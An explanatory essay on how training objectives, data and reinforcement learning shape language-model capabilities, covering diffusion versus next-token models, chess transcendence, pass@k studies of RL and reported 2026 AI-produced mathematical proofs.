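Four of the models show the pattern clearly. Each had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general collection. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks.

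| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU | Loss on PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

All four models predict general text about equally well. But the ones trained on educational pages have less than half the loss of the others on exam questions, and they do slightly worse on everyday questions. Part of the gap on MMLU may come from familiarity with exam style, since a lower loss on the right answer doesn't always mean a model would choose it.

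Mayilvahanan and colleagues used only standard loss functions. Their results are good evidence that data matters more than architecture within that setting, but they can't show how much a different objective would matter.

### Filling in blanks instead

Masked diffusion models provide a more direct test, because they learn from ordinary text with a different objective. During training, a program hides a random share t of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them. The model sees the rest, on both sides of each gap, and predicts the hidden ones. For each text, the loss is

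−(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

averaged over random choices of t and of which tokens to hide. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. It can blank out the guesses it is least confident about and try again.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. They also trained next-token models on the same data. On six tests, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall for the same amount of computing. Only the models with 1 billion parameters had exactly the same architecture and settings, and the larger ones differed slightly in size.

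LLaDA also roughly matched Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| PIQA | 74.4 | 80.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 69.9 | 50.7 |

LLaDA and LLaMA3 learned from different text, and LLaMA3 had over six times as much. Nie and colleagues suspect the data explains both LLaDA's strengths and its weaknesses. Still, LLaDA can answer exam questions, do arithmetic, write code and pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model can therefore acquire this range of abilities without being trained to predict the next token.

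The objective did affect the order in which LLaDA could recall text. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it produced the following line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's two scores were closer together mostly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at producing the following line.

Later models make the comparison harder to interpret. *LLaDA-MoE* (2025) reports a diffusion model trained from scratch that uses 1.4 billion parameters at a time and, after instruction tuning, performs about as well as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the diffusion models in *LLaDA2.0*, which have up to 100 billion parameters, by converting next-token models, because training from scratch costs so much. They say that diffusion models trained from scratch still lag behind the best next-token models, largely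 because of less data and less mature engineering. The conversion relies on the model keeping much of what it learned from next-token prediction.

### What does a different objective change?

Changing the objective can mean that a model needs more computing to reach the same abilities. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1,700 models trained on the same text. Masked diffusion needed 12.8 times as much computing as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. A version with a different architecture, which writes text in blocks of four tokens from left to right, needed 3.0 times as much. Models with the same loss mostly had similar average scores on eight tests, whichever objective they were trained on. These results conflict somewhat with those of Nie and colleagues, who found no such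 gap in test scores but used much more computing and tested fewer models.

Loss isn't always a fair way to compare objectives. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of blanks. At 1.7 billion parameters, it predicted text worse than a next-token model but did better on GSM8K. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds a similar but slight pattern, with random replacement doing relatively well on reasoning and blanks relatively well on knowledge. So the objective may favor some abilities over others, although the effect looks small compared with the difference between training on FineWeb-Edu and training on C4.

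Some apparent effects of the training objective have other causes. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models overtake next-token models when both train repeatedly on a small amount of text. A diffusion model with one billion parameters scored above 33% on MMLU after training on only 1 billion unique tokens. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes a model that kept the next-token loss, with some input tokens hidden, and did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hiding different tokens on each pass, which makes the text harder to memorise.

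The objective can also change a model's tendencies. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small next-token model and a small masked diffusion model on the same children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. The next-token model began 99.8% of its samples with "Once". In the diffusion model's samples, 93.4% of the five-word openings were unique, though some began in the middle of a scene and some samples had grammatical errors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the diffusion model was about a third larger and Vicentino used different settings to generate the samples. It is also little evidence about capabilities, since Vicentino didn't test either model on tasks.

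### Equal loss, unequal networks

Two networks can also have the same objective, data and loss but different abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed this with artificial languages, including one from a random grammar, for which the lowest possible loss could be calculated. The networks learned to fill in a missing token. The team then tested how easily a simple probe could use what the networks had learned to identify hidden parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

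| Network | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss but did worst on both tasks. It gave the right probabilities without representing the grammar in a form a probe could use. Normally trained networks did better than their loss alone guaranteed, and they kept improving on such tasks after the loss had stopped falling. Larger networks also beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by up to 6.9%.

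Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way gradient descent works. Many settings of the weights give the minimum loss. At some of them, called flat, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, while at others they raise it steeply. Each batch of text is a random sample, so the weights keep jittering even at the minimum. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that this jitter gradually moves the weights towards flatter settings. In their experiments, networks with flatter settings did better on the later tasks.

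This seems to contradict the finding that models with the same data and loss have the same capabilities. Lourie and colleagues call that finding the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and base it largely on the work of Mayilvahanan's team. Du and colleagues' exam scores also depended on loss and not on size. The findings fit together better than they first seem to:

- Liu and colleagues saw the differences most clearly close to the lowest possible loss, where the objective has almost nothing left to teach. They note that models of real text are still far from that point, so lowering their loss generally means learning something more about the text.
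- Developers nearly all use similar versions of gradient descent, which probably favour similar solutions. Nobody trains a commercial model to be bad at later tasks.
- The two groups measured different things. If two models gave identical probabilities for every possible prompt, they would answer every question identically, whatever was happening inside them. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by probing the networks or training them further.

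For models built in the usual ways, loss is usually a good guide to test performance, but unusual training can break this correspondence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a case where researchers started with a shallow network and gradually added layers copied from the existing ones. The resulting models did markedly better or worse on tests than expected from their loss alone.

### Is reward enough?

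David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, made a much stronger claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), written with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They hypothesised that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to see nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels. It doesn't need a separate objective for each ability, because its environment makes all of them useful for avoiding hunger. On this view, AlphaZero is narrow because board games require few abilities, and a powerful learner with an equally simple reward would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment.

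The hypothesis fits the idea that breadth comes from what a system must master. The four researchers accept that they can't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and that learning would fail in some environments. Those concessions make the hypothesis hard to test, because if an agent fails to develop an ability, a defender can always say that the environment was too simple, the learning algorithm too weak or the training too short. A reward can also be enough in principle but fail to produce an ability within any practical amount of training. Hide-and-seek took hundreds of millions of games to produce six strategies, and Avida's populations never evolved the hardest logic function when it was the only one rewarded.

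Other critics doubt that a single number can express everything an agent should care about. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that people and animals balance several goals, and that combining these into one score discards information the agent may need when priorities change. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some simple tasks can't be expressed by any reward based only on the agent's current situation and action. These objections mostly concern getting an agent to do what its designers want. They are weaker against the claim about capabilities, since an agent with a badly chosen reward could still become very capable.

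### Prediction without consequences

Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks predicting text is the wrong objective for building intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen if it acts. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because it changes nothing in the outside world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from when it is in use. Patel suggested that imitating people could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that knowledge can't be a starting point unless there is some truth to check it against.

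This is partly right. Pretraining gives a model no practice in acting and dealing with the results, and the networks trained on Manhattan routes handled detours badly. A base model is also trained to match what people wrote, even when they were wrong.

But Sutton's argument doesn't explain the difference in breadth. AlphaZero learned only board games, even though it had a goal, took actions and learned from their results. Language models acquired a far wider range of skills during pretraining, which has none of these features. Developers have also added part of what Sutton asks for. When a program checks a model's mathematics or runs its code during reinforcement learning, the model's answers have consequences and can be judged right or wrong. Patel's suggestion describes this two-stage training fairly well, since the reinforcement learning depends on abilities the model already learned from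 text.

Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn during use is harder to answer. A language model that works out something new in a conversation loses it once it is no longer in the prompt, whereas a hide-and-seek agent that finds a new trick during training keeps it, because training changes its weights.

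## Can training on human text lead past what humans can do?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and Nolfi argues that they would therefore not develop "alien" abilities that no person has. On this argument, a model learns whatever it needs to understand text, and human abilities should be enough for that because human language is shaped by what its speakers can think. The model could still outperform people, because it combines the knowledge of many writers and can take in thousands of words without losing any. By contrast, AlphaZero learned Go from its own games and found strategies that human players hadn't known.

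Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that text prediction has no ceiling at human ability, because predicting what a writer will put next can take more ability than writing it. His examples include lists of large numbers followed by their prime factors, and web pages that print a text after its hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but not feasible to reverse. Similarly, scientists learn their results by running the experiment, while a model has to predict them from the earlier pages of the paper. Predicting a writer's mistakes is also harder than making them.

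Nolfi and Yudkowsky disagree largely because Nolfi writes about understanding text and Yudkowsky writes about predicting it. A reader can fully understand a paper's results without having been able to predict them. The training loss rewards prediction, so it keeps rewarding improvement even after a model understands everything in the text. Yudkowsky is right that the objective doesn't limit a model to human ability, but this doesn't show how far training will get.

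### How hard is the task?

One commenter under the essay reported hearing skilled Google engineers say that models cannot exceed human level because the internet is human-level, and that the hash example had changed the engineers' minds. The essay's critics also mostly accepted that training on human text can lead past human level, but they objected to the stronger claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human and that this is "naked mathematical truth".

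Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that human brains also predict the signals from their senses. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, a friend of Kulveit's had worked on detecting the Higgs boson, which involved predicting the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit later called it a type error to compare "being a human" with "predicting text", because only the first implies a certain standard of performance. Even with a standard added to the second, the two tasks can't be ranked, since GPT-4 predicts text better than any person can but couldn't handle a person's senses well enough to live as a human.

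Kulveit also argued that an incentive to predict something doesn't mean a system will learn to predict it. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they can't.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a text predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But models are nowhere near that limit, so Christiano thought it meant little to call the task hard. He compared text prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive because choosing at random does as well.

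Christiano's other point is more useful for judging actual models. Someone who wants to forecast how a news story will end could have a model predict the ending directly, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano expected such copying to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work, and a model that works this way may have trouble going far beyond the people it copies.

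### Better chess than the players it copied

Another commenter, titotal, argued that a model trained on every human chess game, but no computer games, would learn to predict the world's best players and still lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, someone could prompt a good enough predictor for a game that White wins, and it would have to supply winning moves. titotal conceded that this might work but thought it very inefficient, because a program built to win would play much better with the same amount of computing.

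In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller experiment of this kind. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or rewarding them for winning. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

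| Highest rating in the training games | Network's rating at its best |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear improvement on 1500 |

A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points under the usual rating formula. The first network was therefore far better than anyone it had learned from, though 1500 is an ordinary amateur rating.

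The networks beat their sources only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how the program chooses moves from the network's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network assigns it. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each equally often. A network that predicts the players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At temperature 1 it plays as well as the players do, but near temperature 0 it plays the best move every time. This works like a vote, which the best move wins because the mistakes are split. If the players' mistakes were all the same move, that move would have a probability of 60%, and near temperature 0 the network would play it every time.

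Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, a predictor that samples at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources, because it reproduces their average, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

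Stronger players' moves also vary less. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in games capped at 1500 than in those with lower caps, and they suspect this is why the third network didn't improve on its sources. They write that a 1000-rated player may resemble a "noisy" 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They add that a model's ability to cancel out its sources' errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

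### Knowledge that no single writer has

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can outperform each of its sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about them, and trained language models on the resulting text.

One test looked at whether experts' errors cancel out. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, but a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people tend to share misconceptions, so another test gave each expert a specialty. With enough experts writing mostly about what they knew, a model could get nearly everything right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a question about law leads the model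 towards what lawyers say.

The hardest test required combining two experts' knowledge. If one expert knows who composed a song and another knows where that composer was born, neither alone can say where the song's composer was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, while simple shortcuts got 20%. When it could first write down the connecting fact, such as the composer's name, it got more than 60%.

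These results support Nolfi's expectation that models can outperform individuals by pooling what those individuals know. The last test also produced answers that no expert had, but the researchers had built those answers into the facts, and finding them took only one extra step. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Rewarding right answers

A developer who wants a model to surpass the human text it learned from can train it on an objective other than matching that text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) describes R1 as the first model with public weights to match or beat OpenAI's o1. In one version, called "zero", DeepSeek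 applied this training directly to the base model, without first training it on worked solutions from people.

The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, GRPO, then compares each reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

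If 2 out of 8 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the right ones.

If all 8 of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it is the kind the model most needs to learn. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning may fail to take a model far beyond what it could already do. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to match human text, but it can only reward solutions that the model happens to produce.

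### Counting many attempts

Researchers have tried to find out whether this training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Their main tool is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. To estimate it, they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

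where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

One model can solve more problems than another when each gets a single attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. For example, on a test of ten problems, model A might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, A solves 10% on average and B solves 60%. With 64 attempts per problem, A solves an average of 99.9% at least once, while B still solves 60%.

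Yue and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern when they compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition math problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
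| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve a problem on one attempt, but it solved fewer problems when each model had 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, another trained version of the base model solved 19 problems given many attempts, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, and concluded that current training of this kind makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

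Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, since a competition answer is often just a number. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult school-level problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. In programming, a solution is also very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve when Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The result suggests that small models can learn new ways to reason but have trouble finding them by trial and error.

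### Sharpening or adding?

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as requiring reliable success, so a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't have the capability to solve it. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to nine in ten, the model has gained that capability by this definition, even if it could already have produced every line of the solution. Yue and colleagues use a looser standard that counts one valid solution in a few hundred attempts. They acknowledge that the number of attempts must be limited, because with astronomically many, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof.

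Reliability at each step matters most for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will produce the proof 37% of the time. Making a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore let it solve much harder problems, and a test on short problems won't show this.

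Later studies give mixed answers. A 2025 project called ProRL trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the base model missed even with many attempts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on a wide range of tasks raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Those gains show that long training helps, but a better average score alone doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problems before.

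Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a test where they knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained it on puzzles in which rules replace strings of letters. For instance, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was correct. Some strings were so long that applying one rule at a time would exceed the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

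On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". None of these merged steps had appeared as single steps in pretraining, and the network reused them across problems.

The researchers also tried training the network only on its own successful solutions. It improved faster at first but then stalled, because a successful solution can contain invalid steps, and the network learned those too. GRPO also uses failed solutions, so it discouraged steps that appeared often in them. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits.

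This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than reweight solutions that a base model already produces at a practical rate. But the new steps were combinations of familiar ones, and the network needed suitable pretraining before it could combine them.

In other experiments, models didn't invent a strategy they lacked during reinforcement learning, so it had to be supplied from outside. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports results for models that had learned from worked solutions that reasoned only forwards, only backwards, or in a mixture of both. Reinforcement learning taught the model with both strategies to choose the better one for each problem. The models with only one strategy improved on harder problems and then stalled at about 60% and 50%.

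Cai and colleagues dealt with groups in which every answer was wrong by giving the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then returning to reinforcement learning. After three of these rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The method needs few solutions, but they still have to come from a teacher with knowledge that the model lacks.

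The length of training also seems to matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning, though the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. But another 2,000 training steps after progress seemed to stop raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when formatting was ignored.

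Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many used school or competition problems that people had already solved. They show that a short training run on a small model mainly makes its existing abilities more reliable, and that longer or better-designed training can build new procedures out of old ones. They can't show how far this process goes in the largest models.

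### Proofs that people had not found

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. One result concerns two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than by known methods. The first assumption is about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The second was that the exponent couldn't be lowered below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

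Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that month that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, before counting overhead. The result matters because many researchers had believed that no such saving was possible.

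Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving a large class of difficult problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Aaronson also reports AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey (October 2026), in a note on the algorithm, says most experts had thought n log n was the best possible.

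These results show that a system whose training starts from human text can go beyond what people have achieved. They are harder to explain by the cancelling out of human errors, because nobody had written down a correct proof. Pooling human knowledge may still have helped, since a model trained on many branches of mathematics can connect ideas that no single mathematician had put together.

The results are much weaker evidence about what text prediction alone can do. Little is public about how the companies trained these models. Little is known about the 3SUM model except that it was internal to Anthropic. OpenAI (October 2026), in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, says that it monitors every reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so it clearly uses reinforcement learning on its strongest models. It would be surprising if the system behind the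 Unique Games proof had been trained only to predict text.

The amount of work also matters. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That is about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. The article also reports a dispute over how much of the approach was the agents' own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

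Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of search because a program can check a formal proof. A system can make thousands of attempts and keep one that works. History and management have no such checker, and a reward based on people's judgement may bring back a human limit, because people can't reliably reward an answer they can't recognise as better.

Nolfi's hypothesis is harder to refute than the simple claim of a human ceiling. People also prove theorems, so even an original proof, if mathematicians can read and check it, arguably shows a human kind of ability at a higher level. But if every result people can understand counts as human in kind, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the hypothesis.

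A more direct test of prediction alone would be to give the base version of one of these models, before any reinforcement learning, the same proof checker and the same number of attempts. If it proved the same theorems, the later training would have added only speed. It would probably fail at most of them, even if it could often find each step, because the chance of getting every step right falls as a proof gets longer.
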